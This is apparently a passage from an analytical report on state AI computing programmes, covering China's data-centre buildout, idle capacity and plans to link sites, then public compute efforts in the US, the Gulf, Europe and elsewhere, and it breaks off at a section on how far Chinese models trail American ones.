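In February 2022 the Chinese government launched "East Data, West Computing", a project to process data from the rich east in western regions with plentiful renewable energy and cooler weather, according to ICDS's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025). About 80% of the country's compute was then in the east and 70% of its renewable energy in the west. The planners chose eight hubs. *"Eastern Data, Western Compute" is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick for the newsletter ChinaTalk, points out that only Guizhou, Gansu, Ningxia and Inner Mongolia are remote. The other four hubs surround the largest cities. In 2025 the provinces with the most data-centre capacity were Hebei, Guangdong and Jiangsu, all on the coast.

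The industry ministry (MIIT) and five other bodies then issued the *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023). It set a target of 300 EFLOPS for 2025, with 35% from "intelligent" compute, meaning chips suited to AI. It also called for 50 intelligent computing centres, and for closer scrutiny of new projects in areas where less than half of the racks were in use. The ministry therefore knew in 2023 about the risk of empty centres. By June 2026 China had more than 500 intelligent computing centres, according to 郭 (2026), *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱*, a commentary for the business newspaper Yicai. Definitions may have changed, but exceeding the target tenfold suggests that the scrutiny stopped few projects.

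In April 2026 the leadership made a national computing network one of "six networks" in its infrastructure plans, alongside water, electricity, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) describes a layout of eight hubs, ten data-centre clusters and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply. In October the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued guidelines for integrating the network. The emphasis has moved from building data centres in the west to connecting existing ones.

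### Two trillion yuan or four

Accounts of the programme cite two large sums that measure different things. The smaller comes from a Bloomberg report relayed by Constantin (2026) in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia*. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on AI data centres over five years. Local suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology, including AI chips. State-owned China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the centres, which would be connected in one grid by 2028.

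The larger sum is public but vaguer. In July 2026 the commission's spokesman, Jiang Yi, cited an estimate by unnamed institutions that the computing network would bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030 (刘, 2026, *十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*). He added that companies make most of the investment in computing (每日经济新闻, 2026, *国家发改委：机构测算“十五五”时期算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元*). The 4 trillion yuan is therefore a forecast of total spending, not a state budget, and Jiang attached no 80% rule to it. Nobody has shown that the government doubled its plan between June and July. The two sums may overlap, since spending by the state telecoms companies could count towards both.

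Even the larger sum, spread evenly over five years, comes to about $120 billion a year, a sixth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the leading American cloud companies outspend the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. He suggests that Chinese companies may need to spend less because they also use state-backed data centres. If so, part of the state's money replaces private investment instead of adding to it.

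Ma also finds that the programme has a second purpose, which is to create demand for electricity. The energy plan released in June treats computing as a source of such demand, and many of the newer clusters are in regions that produce more wind and solar power than the grid can take. A data centre there can serve the energy plan well even if it does little for AI.

### What the official capacity figure counts

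Official capacity more than tripled in 15 months. The figures below come from 环球网's *2025中国算力大会:截至今年6月底智能算力规模达788EFLOPS* (2025), Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) and 黃's *发改委：截至3月底我国智能算力規模188萬P，為去年兩倍* (2026). Those for the last two dates come from Xinhua and the Bulgarian newspaper 24 часа (2026).

| Date | AI capacity, EFLOPS | Increase since previous date |
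|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 788 | – |
| December 2025 | 1,590 | 102% in six months |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | 18% in three months |
| June 2026 | 2,185 | 16% in three months |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | 19% in three months |

The September figure was 146% higher than a year earlier, but much of that growth happened in late 2025. Growth since December has been equivalent to about 1.9-fold a year. The figures come from three different agencies, so small differences between quarters mean little, but the slowdown is too large to dismiss for that reason.

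If 2,592 EFLOPS refers to ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, as it probably does, it equals about 2.6 million H100s. 聯合新聞網's *大陸各地算力需求旺 僅七省上架率超75%* (2026) explicitly gives the June figure in 16-bit terms, and a 环球网 report does the same for December. The September reports don't state the precision, but their figure continues the same series.

None of these reports specifies whether officials use dense or sparse rates. Some chips can skip zeros in a suitably arranged model, and their makers advertise a "sparse" rate twice as high as the normal, "dense" one. If every operator reported sparse rates, China's capacity would be only 1.3 million H100-equivalents.

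Chip supply provides a rough check on the two readings. Between December and September, capacity grew by about 1,000 EFLOPS, which is a million H100-equivalents on the dense reading and half a million on the sparse one. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's output for the whole of 2026 at 880,000 H100-equivalents, or about 660,000 over nine months. Other Chinese designers and foreign chips could plausibly account for the rest of the million, while half a million would be less than Huawei's output alone. The dense reading therefore fits somewhat better, although the evidence is weak because of installation delays and Epoch AI's use of 8-bit arithmetic. The true figure is probably nearer 2.6 million H100-equivalents than 1.3 million.

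Total data-centre electricity use can't show how much of China's installed AI capacity is being used. Chinese data centres consumed 170 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to am730's *首份AI及能源發展年度報告 全國算力用電量年均增逾千億度* (2026). At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, the 1.6 million H100-equivalents installed by the end of that year would have used at most 20 terawatt-hours. Ordinary servers and less efficient chips used the rest, so AI capacity could double without changing the total much.

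The capacity series also can't show how far China exceeded its 2023 target. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn't enough* puts China's total computing power in 2024 at 268 EFLOPS, whereas AI chips alone provided 788 EFLOPS by mid-2025. Part of that jump probably comes from a change in the numerical precision that officials use. Huawei's Ascend 950 system, which links 1,024 chips, provides 1 EFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic or 2 EFLOPS in 4-bit, according to 杨 (2026), in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. A province could double its reported capacity by using the 4-bit figure.

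### How much of it is idle

In 2024 闫, a researcher at a Shanghai planning institute, was already describing shortages alongside idle capacity. Irene and Nick cite a report in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily about a centre more than 20 kilometres outside a western city. Servers filled less than half of its racks, and customers used less than 30% of those servers' capacity, so the site ran at less than 15% of what it could have delivered if full. The Strategist gives utilisation rates of 20–30% for some western centres. Journalists had reason to pick these bad cases, so the figures don't provide a national average.

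Rack occupancy in China's data centres was 71.4% in June 2026, according to a commentary in Study Times, a newspaper of the Central Party School, summarised in The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder*. 聯合新聞網 reports that only seven provinces exceed 75%. The national rate is much better than the stories from 2024 and 2025 would suggest, and it is above the government's old target of 65% for the new hubs. But it covers ordinary data centres as well as AI ones, and it counts a rack as occupied even if nobody uses the chips in it.

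郭 gives a much lower figure, an "actual utilisation rate" of 36.8% for AI compute, and concludes that more than 60% of it stands idle. Economic Daily repeated both claims in November. 郭 compiled the number from several official and commercial sources and doesn't define it. If it means that customers use the chips for 36.8% of the available hours, most of the capacity is idle. If it means that the chips achieve 36.8% of their peak arithmetic rate, that is close to the 40% that a well-run training cluster achieves, and little of the capacity is idle. 郭 compares the figure with a vacancy rate of about 1% in North American data centres, but vacancy measures empty space. The Chinese equivalent would be the 28.6% of racks that are empty, which is still far higher than the North American rate.

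His breakdown by type of centre is more informative than the average.

| Type of centre | Reported use |
|---|---|
| 10,000 chips or more | Over 70% of racks occupied, 25–40% utilisation of the servers |
| Thousands of chips, leading projects | 60–85% |
| Thousands of chips, most state-owned and western projects | 25–45% |

The differences between centres of similar size are hard to explain by definitions alone. They suggest that idle capacity is a real problem at many local projects, even if the national average exaggerates it.

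Xi Jinping addressed the problem on 16 October 2026, when he visited Ulanqab, a computing hub in Inner Mongolia. By the end of June the city had attracted 89 data-centre projects with total investment of more than 500 billion yuan, according to 联合早报's *习近平考察中国AI算力重镇乌兰察布*. That is an eighth of the 4 trillion yuan forecast for the whole country, though some of it may be spending from before 2026 or money that investors never commit. Xi warned against blind competition and development that ignores local conditions, but he showed no wish to stop construction. He praised the industry's prospects and asked officials to finish the remaining projects on schedule.

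In November, a commentator in Study Times was harsher, accusing localities of rushing to secure land and resources and of buying chips without properly assessing what customers needed. Centres that attract no business can't recover their costs, which leaves local state-owned companies with debts. The criticism is more credible because it came from a party newspaper, and the party has little reason to exaggerate the failures of its own programme. The commentator may still have chosen severe examples to discipline local officials.

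### How a surplus and a shortage can coexist

Many of the idle chips are poorly suited to large models. 郭 reports that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips have more customers than they can serve, while most of those with lesser-known brands stand idle. Weaker chips are hard to use because a large model has to be split across more of them. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen chips with 64 gigabytes each can just hold it, but it takes 63 chips with 16 gigabytes each, and those spend far more of their time exchanging data. As models grew, centres that had bought cheaper chips lost the customers they had expected.

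Software makes the problem worse. 聯合新聞網 reports that a co-founder of Qingcheng Jizhi, which sells tools for running AI on Chinese chips, said many customers had bought domestic machines they could not run efficiently. He has an interest in the claim, but Economic Daily gives an example that supports it. Staff at one centre did not know the chips' software libraries well, and utilisation stayed low until the manufacturer's engineers came to work on site and raised it above 80%. For some of the idle capacity, better engineers would therefore help more than better chips.

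Most of the centres are also too small to train large general models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, finds that this requires a cluster of at least 10,000 advanced chips, while a much smaller centre can train small models or serve users. By September 2026, 52 centres in China, about one in ten, had more than 10,000 AI chips each. Many of the others had planned for large training runs, but they now compete for work that customers often prefer to run nearby.

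Even paying customers leave chips idle. Fang Lei, chairman of the computing company DataCanvas, told China Securities Journal that most customers, other than developers of large models, rarely use more than 20% of the GPUs they rent for a single business purpose. He compared them to people who rent a car for a month and drive it for two or three days. Fang sells computing by the amount used, so he has a commercial interest in this claim, but his account suggests that a fully rented centre may do little computing.

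Old buildings are another reason. SemiAnalysis found that older data centres with low power per rack were often unsuitable for AI servers and expensive to convert. A server with eight H100s requires about 10.2 kilowatts. If a hall supplies 5 kilowatts per rack, each server uses slightly more than two racks' worth of power, so at least one other rack has to stay empty. Rack occupancy can therefore be low in a hall that has no electricity to spare, and an AI developer can't use the empty racks.

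Distance also explains some of the idleness, though less than the choice of chips does. By 郭's figures, the west has 32.6% of China's AI capacity but only 11% of the demand, while the east has 55.9% of the capacity and 74% of the demand. Matching capacity to demand would require more than a fifth of the national total to serve customers in another region. He says the network delay between some regions and Shanghai reaches 100 milliseconds, too long for uses such as self-driving cars. The planning commission puts the delay between hubs at under 20 milliseconds. Both can be right, because a customer's data also crosses local networks and may take an indirect route. Light takes only about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometres through fibre and back, so most of a 100-millisecond delay comes from the network rather than the distance, and engineers can reduce it. Someone who waits several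 seconds for a chatbot's answer would not notice the delay anyway.

The last cause is that local officials benefit from building. The Strategist reports that provinces competed for data centres with subsidies, cheap rent and tax breaks to raise their output, and that Shaanxi built 22 large ones without being a hub. An official can claim credit for an investment when construction starts, and has often moved to another post before the debts fall due. Xi complained about this at an earlier party meeting, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

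Some governments now subsidise users as well. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, offers 50 million yuan a year in computing vouchers, according to 廉 (2026). DataCanvas charges 18 yuan for an hour of computing at 312 × 10^12 operations per second. At that price, the vouchers would pay for about 0.1 EFLOPS of continuous computing, less than a thousandth of the city's 125 EFLOPS. Even if they covered only a tenth of each bill, they would support less than 1% of the city's total.

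Central support may weaken the discipline further. The Korea Times reports that, by the official count, local governments' hidden debts fell from 14.3 trillion yuan to 6.5 trillion in the two years to the end of 2025, because Beijing has been letting them issue official bonds instead. This was a sensible way to reduce the risk of defaults, but it could also lead local officials to expect that someone will eventually cover their debts, which is how a soft budget constraint begins. State ownership alone isn't the problem. In 郭's account, the three state telecoms companies, with 28% of the market, make a profit overall. The idle capacity belongs mainly to local state platforms and small operators that built first and looked for customers later.

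### Whether demand will fill the empty centres

Defenders of the programme reply that infrastructure always looks excessive at first. Dong Longfei, a senior executive at the chip designer Moore Threads, compares today's computing centres to railways and motorways, and says that supply already falls short of demand. His company has a commercial interest in that view, but usage figures partly support it. The National Data Administration put daily usage at about 100 billion tokens in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026. The latest rise was 40% in about a quarter, while AI capacity rose by 18%. The news agency PRIME, citing Yicai, reports that an executive at Tencent's cloud business for finance thinks demand is growing three times as fast as supply.

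Token counts give a rough estimate of the compute needed to serve users. If the average model uses 30 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, 140 trillion tokens a day require 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or an average of about 97 EFLOPS. Chips that serve users often achieve only 10–30% of their peak rate, so the work would occupy between 320 and 970 EFLOPS, or 17–52% of China's capacity in March. Training and experiments would add to this. The range is too wide to show how much capacity was idle, but even the low end is no longer a small part of the total. If usage keeps growing faster than capacity, it could absorb a large surplus within a year or two, though more efficient methods would slow this by reducing the compute per token.

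Rack figures also support the defenders' case. If 71.4% of the 13.7 million racks China had at the end of 2025 are in use, customers occupy 9.8 million, or about 90% of the number that existed in June 2025. Demand has thus grown, but new data centres have kept the occupancy rate down.

But a railway lasts for decades, whereas a chip that sits unused for two years loses about 40% of its value. Scarcity can offset this for the best products, and 郭 reports that some advanced cards still sell for 70% of their original price after five years. A card that its first owner could not use would not sell for that much. The defence is therefore convincing for buildings, power lines and good chips, which later customers can use, but not for the weak chips at local centres, which become less useful each year as demand for advanced models grows.

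Cheap electricity lowers the cost of AI compute less than its advocates suggest. The planning commission justified the western project partly on the grounds that power can make up 70% of a data centre's operating costs. But operating costs exclude the chips, and ChinaTalk estimates that electricity makes up only about 5% of the three-year cost of a 400-megawatt AI facility. Western solar power can cost 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 in the east, but that saving would lower the total cost by less than 3%. Cheap power matters more for centres with domestic chips, which use more electricity for the same work. In November 2025 the government began to pay up to half of those centres' power bills.

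Plentiful electricity is a greater advantage to China than cheap electricity. China's energy administration expects data centres to use 800 terawatt-hours in 2030, 630 more than in 2025, according to am730. It also wants the grid to keep a 10% margin above peak demand, according to 世界新聞網's *十五五算力需求飆升 中國料年增3個上海用電量*. An official of the China Center for Information Industry Development forecasts nearly 10,000 EFLOPS of AI capacity by 2030. Even if Chinese chips needed twice as much power as H100s, that capacity would use only about 250 terawatt-hours. China is planning for far more electricity than its expected AI chips would need, so it could quickly use extra chips if it could get them.

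The evidence that China builds computing centres quickly is mixed. 郭 gives two to three years as the usual construction time and nine months as the record, for a prefabricated centre in Wuhu. American developers are no slower. China's lead is in the power plants and transmission lines around the centres, which take American developers much longer to obtain.

### Linking the sites

The government's main remedy is to connect idle centres with customers who lack compute. If 郭's 36.8% means hours in use, raising it to 60% would bring another 600,000 H100-equivalents into use. Huawei's entire estimated output for 2026 would add only about 530,000 at the same rate of use. China can't buy enough advanced chips, and making better use of the ones it has is its cheapest source of additional compute.

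A network can do this in two ways. The easier is to send each whole job to a centre with free chips. China has built more than 70 transmission corridors between hubs and other regions for this purpose, and a national platform lists over 2,000 computing products from more than 200 suppliers. By the end of September another national platform had brought together 362 EFLOPS, according to 聯合新聞網, or 14% of the country's AI capacity. A listed chip may not be rented, and the platforms' operators have published much more about what is on offer than about the jobs customers send.

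Differences between chips limit this kind of sharing. A program written for Nvidia's chips may need months of work before it runs well on another brand, so an idle centre with different chips can't readily take over work from a full one. Ying Zhiwei, a vice-president of the chip designer Hygon, told reporters that shared computing needs a common unit of measurement, because otherwise each company's hardware is like a separate currency (聯合新聞網). Economic Daily adds that centres with different owners have no trusted way to meter work and settle bills.

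The harder way is to join distant sites for a single training run. Liu Yunjie, chief scientist at Purple Mountain Laboratories in Nanjing, proposed this in October in Qiushi, the party's main theoretical journal, calling it a "high-speed rail for computing power" (translation by the newsletter Ginger River). He writes that Chinese tests of training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single cluster. He says the ordinary internet is unsuitable because transmission efficiency on a traditional network halves when more than 0.5% of data packets are lost, and falls almost to zero above 1%.

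The 98% figure is plausible, but its meaning depends on the size of the model and the capacity of the connection. Suppose two sites train a model with 100 billion parameters, take ten seconds to process a batch, and exchange 16 bits per parameter after each one. A single link of 400 gigabits per second carries the exchange in four seconds while the chips work on other parts of the calculation, so they lose almost no time. With a trillion parameters and the same batch time, the exchange takes 40 seconds, and the chips are idle three-quarters of the time unless the operator installs several more links.

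Ginger River's introduction relies on Liu's account of the result and omits the size of the model, the number and type of chips, and the capacity of the link. Liu leads research on such networks, so he is well placed to know but also has a reason to be enthusiastic. Until other engineers can examine those details, the test is evidence that long-distance training can work under some conditions, as Epoch AI's calculations for American sites also suggest, but not that China can combine its hundreds of existing centres into one large computer.

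Mixed hardware is the main reason for doubt. Suppose an operator adds 1,000 chips to a training run that already uses 1,000 chips of twice the speed, and divides the work equally. The fast chips finish their half and wait, so the run goes no faster than before. If the operator gives the slow chips only a third of the work, the run can go up to 50% faster, but somebody has to rebalance the work for every combination of chips. 郭 reports that efficiency drops steeply when operators link different makes of chip. China is also building large sites with uniform chips, which avoid this problem. One in Zhengzhou already runs 60,000 domestic AI chips.

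Linking the sites also does not change why localities built them. Economic Daily suggests that governments should approve a new centre only after its developer has signed up customers, and should subsidise users instead of builders. The approval rule would go further than the 2023 plan, which called only for closer scrutiny where occupancy was low. It would work only if officials enforced it against projects their superiors wanted built.

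## Public programmes in the United States, the Gulf, Europe and elsewhere

China's government can tell state telecoms companies to build computing centres, and it now has centres that need customers. Other governments usually need funding from a legislature, permission from a foreign government or backing from private investors before they can start. Their more common problem is that most of the capacity they have announced hasn't been built yet.

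### The United States

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Its director, Darío Gil of the Energy Department, wants to double within a decade the productivity of the $1 trillion the United States spends each year on research and development, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*. The department contributes supercomputers, scientific data and grants. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that after a year, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and companies another $2.5 billion.

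Both sums may overstate the new money. The agencies may be counting research they would have funded anyway, and *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Gil has had to deny diverting funds from other science. Companies are mostly giving services. Microsoft's $60 million is $40 million in cloud credits over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support (Burt, 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Credits count at the supplier's selling price, which may be well above what the computing costs to provide.

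The mission's first dedicated supercomputer, Lux, opened at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in November 2026. It has just over 4,000 AMD chips and a peak rate of 20 EFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*. That is equivalent to about 10,000 H100s. AMD helped to pay for Lux and gets about half of the computing time, which leaves Genesis researchers with the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s, less than 1% of the capacity at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus. Their first projects include designing fusion plants, modelling alloys and forecasting river flows in the Tennessee Valley. The department also owns El Capitan, Frontier and Aurora, three of the four fastest machines on the TOP500 list, but the list ranks machines by their speed in the 64-bit arithmetic needed for physical simulations, so it is a poor guide to AI capacity.

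Stargate is a private project, although its founders announced it at the White House. In January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX said they would spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. Trump promised to help with permits, and local governments have offered tax reductions. But the companies choose the sites, raise the money, decide who uses the chips and bear the losses. A federal guarantee of their debts could shift some of those losses to the government, which would soften the companies' budget constraint. OpenAI's finance chief suggested such a guarantee for chip financing in November 2025, then withdrew the suggestion.

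The federal government also offers land. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for private data centres and power plants. It had earlier set the end of 2027 as its target for starting operations on federal land.

Subsidies for chip factories could increase supply, but more slowly. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in manufacturing incentives as well as a tax credit. TSMC's award of up to $6.6 billion is 4% of the $165 billion it plans to invest in Arizona, so the grant alone can't explain the investment. In August 2025 the government took a stake of just under 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which it had already promised as grants. Taxpayers now share in any gains, but the deal funded little that the grants wouldn't have. The stake also gives the government a financial reason to favour Intel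 over its competitors.

### The Gulf

Gulf states supply capital, land and electricity, while American companies supply the chips and account for many of the customers. The UAE's largest project is a planned 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. Its first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster led by G42, an AI company that the president's brother controls.

According to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (The National, 2026), the UAE coordinates power planning unusually well because state-backed companies plan power plants, transmission and much of the demand together. But the full campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year, a quarter of national consumption. Two projects under way, a solar plant with batteries and a gas plant, should provide 2 gigawatts of steady supply. Even if all of it went to the campus, it would cover less than half of what the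 full campus needs.

American export licences constrained the campus before electricity did. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. The two governments unveiled the campus in May 2025, but the US Commerce Department did not approve chips for G42 until November, when it allowed up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At about 2.3 kilowatts each, 35,000 chips would use roughly 80 megawatts, less than half of the first 200-megawatt stage. The rest requires further approvals or chips that American partners bring under their own licences.

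After Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain in March 2026, four people familiar with the project told Reuters that the campus would probably become a network of smaller sites, some perhaps underground. Splitting it up would make it harder to destroy but more expensive, because each site would need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling. G42 says work is progressing as planned, and El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial?* reported in October that the first 200 megawatts were almost finished.

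Saudi Arabia's programme runs through Humain, which belongs to the kingdom's Public Investment Fund. Humain also needs American licences, and received the same approval as G42 in November 2025. According to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*, by September 2026 Humain was running Nvidia and AMD clusters for government and business users, and the software company Adobe was preparing to move some work there.

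Humain's targets far exceed its known projects. It wants 1.7 gigawatts in 2027 and 3 gigawatts by 2030. In October it agreed to install up to 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems. The first 14 megawatts are due to start arriving by the end of the year. Builders have started on 100 megawatts at Oxagon on the Red Sea, and MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that the company is seeking a contractor for another 100 megawatts. These total at most 284 megawatts, a sixth of the 2027 target, so other partners' sites would have to supply the rest.

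Humain's next difficulty is finding customers. It says it will sign them up before building and use their contracts to attract outside finance, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The Dutch cloud company Nebius has made a preliminary agreement to take half of Oxagon's first 100 megawatts from late 2027, and an unnamed American client has reserved 50 of the 84 megawatts of Nvidia systems. Signing customers first is sounder than building first, as many Chinese localities did, but Nebius isn't yet a paying customer.

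### Europe

EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers, has deployed 12, including JUPITER in Germany. Researchers, companies and public bodies apply for time on them. EuroHPC also oversees 19 "AI factories", which combine computing with free support for start-ups and small firms. Some are running and others are still under construction, according to Diário de Notícias' *Comissão "lamenta" atraso nas "gigafábricas" de IA, mas entende*.

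Industry-led groups would build and operate the proposed AI gigafactories, and the EU and member states would buy computing time as an anchor customer (EuroHPC JU, *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call*, 2026). The tender calls for up to four sites with at least 75,000 advanced processors each and three with at least 100,000, or about 600,000 in total. If each processor had 2.5 times the peak rate of an H100, roughly what Nvidia's 2025 chips achieve, the seven sites together would have about twice New Carlisle's present capacity, and more with newer chips.

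The European Commission hopes to raise €30 billion for AI gigafactories, including up to €10 billion of public money. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that only about €1 billion of the EU's share is firmly committed, and member states are expected to match it. Most of the remaining public money depends on a long-term budget that governments have not yet agreed. Portugal, which is negotiating a joint bid with Spain, has authorised up to €200 million for computing time and expects EuroHPC to match it in the first phase. ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026) puts the total cost of the Portuguese part at about €4 billion. First-phase public money would therefore cover at most about 10% of that cost, compared with up to a third in the Commission's overall plan.

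The timetable has slipped repeatedly. The Commission's president announced the plan in February 2025, and officials at one point expected to select projects by the end of that year. EuroHPC opened the tender in July 2026 with a deadline of 12 November. ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026) reports that EuroHPC has since moved the deadline for the larger sites to 30 December. The deadline for the smaller ones is now February 2027. Member states had asked for time to arrange their financing. If EuroHPC signs contracts in mid-2027 and operators meet the 18-month limit, the first sites will open around the end of 2028.

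The tender sets each site's size as a number of up-to-date processors, so the plan keeps pace with improvements in chips but not with growth in the number bought worldwide. At the recent growth rate of about 85% a year, each year of delay cuts a gigafactory's share of that year's new chips by almost half.

Some bidders now doubt that they would have enough customers. Fakti's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* cites industry experts who say that very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. These experts also object to a rule that sites must split their capacity equally between training models and running them, because they estimate demand at 30% training and 70% running. If customers filled the 50,000 processors that a large site reserves for running models, demand in that ratio would use only about 21,000 of the 50,000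 training processors, leaving nearly 29% of the site idle.

In December, Presse Augsburg's *Bericht* relayed a Handelsblatt report that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos had left a bid led by the German builder Hochtief. But the Czech bidder České Radiokomunikace has agreements with two customers that want tens of megawatts between them, according to Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*. Doubts about the tender come largely from companies that would benefit from easier terms, so they point more to problems with its design than to a lack of demand in Europe.

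### India, South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

India relies on private providers for most of its programme and subsidises researchers and start-ups that rent the providers' chips. By late 2025 the providers had offered about 38,000 chips. The government allocated 4,096 H100s, about a tenth of that number, to the start-up Sarvam AI for six months. The providers bear much of the risk that chips will sit idle, though the number offered doesn't show how many are in use.

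South Korea announced in October 2025 that it would obtain more than 260,000 Nvidia chips, about 50,000 of them for the government and the rest for companies such as Samsung and Naver. That year's public budget paid for about 13,000. Japan's ABCI 3.0, a public machine with 6,128 H200s, has served universities and companies since January 2025.

Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol has given researchers access to 5,448 Nvidia chips since July 2025. In 2024 a new government cancelled an £800 million supercomputer planned for Edinburgh, saying its predecessor had not set aside the money, but it revived the project the following year.

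### The first constraint each programme met

The table compares the larger programmes by what they have announced, what is running and which shortage held them back first.

| Programme | Announced | Operating in late 2026 | First constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission | Lux, and the Discovery supercomputer for delivery in 2028 | Lux, with half its time for Genesis, and older laboratory machines | Appropriations |
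| UAE campus | 5 GW | First 200 MW almost finished in October | Chip licences |
| Humain | 3 GW by 2030 | Nvidia and AMD clusters | Chip licences, then customers |
| EU gigafactories | About 600,000 processors | None | Public budgets, then customers |
| United Kingdom | £750 million supercomputer in 2030 | Isambard-AI, 5,448 chips | Appropriations |

The White House asked for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow about $468 million for Genesis work, and in late November the department was still operating at the previous year's funding levels. Gil told FedScoop that the mission was "limited by funding". He had a reason to say so while Congress was setting his budget, but the department received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, which supports his claim.

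Electricity was not the first constraint on any of these programmes. Most are small compared with private projects, and some governments have reserved power in advance. Portugal has guaranteed its proposed site a connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, enough for about 100,000 of today's chips.

None of these programmes ran short of skilled staff first either, but this is weak evidence that they have enough. A programme may not discover that it lacks engineers until its chips arrive, as happened at some of China's centres. Gil describes a related problem that already exists: scientists have collected a great deal of data that AI systems can't use until somebody cleans and documents it, which he says still requires a huge effort.

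### Capacity that does not aim at the frontier

Most of these governments could not match the leading companies' spending, so judging them only by whether they produce the best models would be unfair. A public computer can support socially valuable work with little commercial appeal, such as predicting water levels for a regional power system. University groups often have many capable researchers and few chips, and the production formula predicts the largest gain from added compute in that situation.

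This supports paying for access, which a government can do without owning the machine. With credits and rental subsidies, the supplier still owns the chips as they age. At $3 per chip-hour, Microsoft's $40 million in credits would buy about 13 million hours, roughly what Genesis gets from Lux in a year. Ownership makes more sense where researchers need steady access for many years, or where the data is too sensitive to hand to a company.

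Independence from foreign suppliers is a separate goal, and local construction achieves only part of it. Portugal's government wants to keep the processing of its most sensitive data under national control. A domestic site with a domestic operator could provide that, but Richardson and colleagues found that American companies operate 56% of AI-related data-centre projects outside the United States, measured by investment value. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure chips for the gigafactories. If the United States stopped selling chips to Europe, their owners could keep using the ones they had, but this would protect them less as newer chips came out.

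Independence also conflicts with the need for customers. In March 2026 the industry group EAIF (2026) asked for a rule that reserves gigafactory capacity for European users, with priority for start-ups, small firms and researchers. The rule would keep American cloud companies from taking over a publicly funded site, but it would also exclude some of the customers most able to fill one. Humain has made the opposite choice and wants to sell computing abroad as oil revenue becomes less important. It can therefore succeed without producing a leading Saudi model if foreign customers pay enough to cover the cost.

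Measured against their own goals, Europe's existing supercomputers are doing better than the gigafactories, because they already give researchers access to machines that few universities could buy. Genesis has a much harder goal. Doubling research productivity in ten years requires growth of about 7% a year, and there is no agreed way to measure it. The programme could fall well short of that and still be worthwhile, since raising the productivity of $1 trillion of research by 0.5% for one year would be worth as much as the agencies' $5 billion. The Energy Department could look for such a gain by comparing the projects it funded with those it narrowly rejected. This would also help separate the programme's contribution from that of the commercial AI tools scientists already use.

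## Model comparisons that test whether more compute brings more capability

American models lead Chinese ones by less than they would if compute alone determined capability. The United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, but the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier.

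The 16-fold figure for the American advantage depends on which chips are counted. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) attributes it to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and describes it as an advantage in training compute. China's official capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s. If half of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide were in the United States, American capacity was only about six times as large. That ratio probably understates the American advantage, because the Chinese total includes many idle or unsuitable chips. For chips that can train advanced models, the true ratio is probably between six and 16.

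### How far behind Chinese models are

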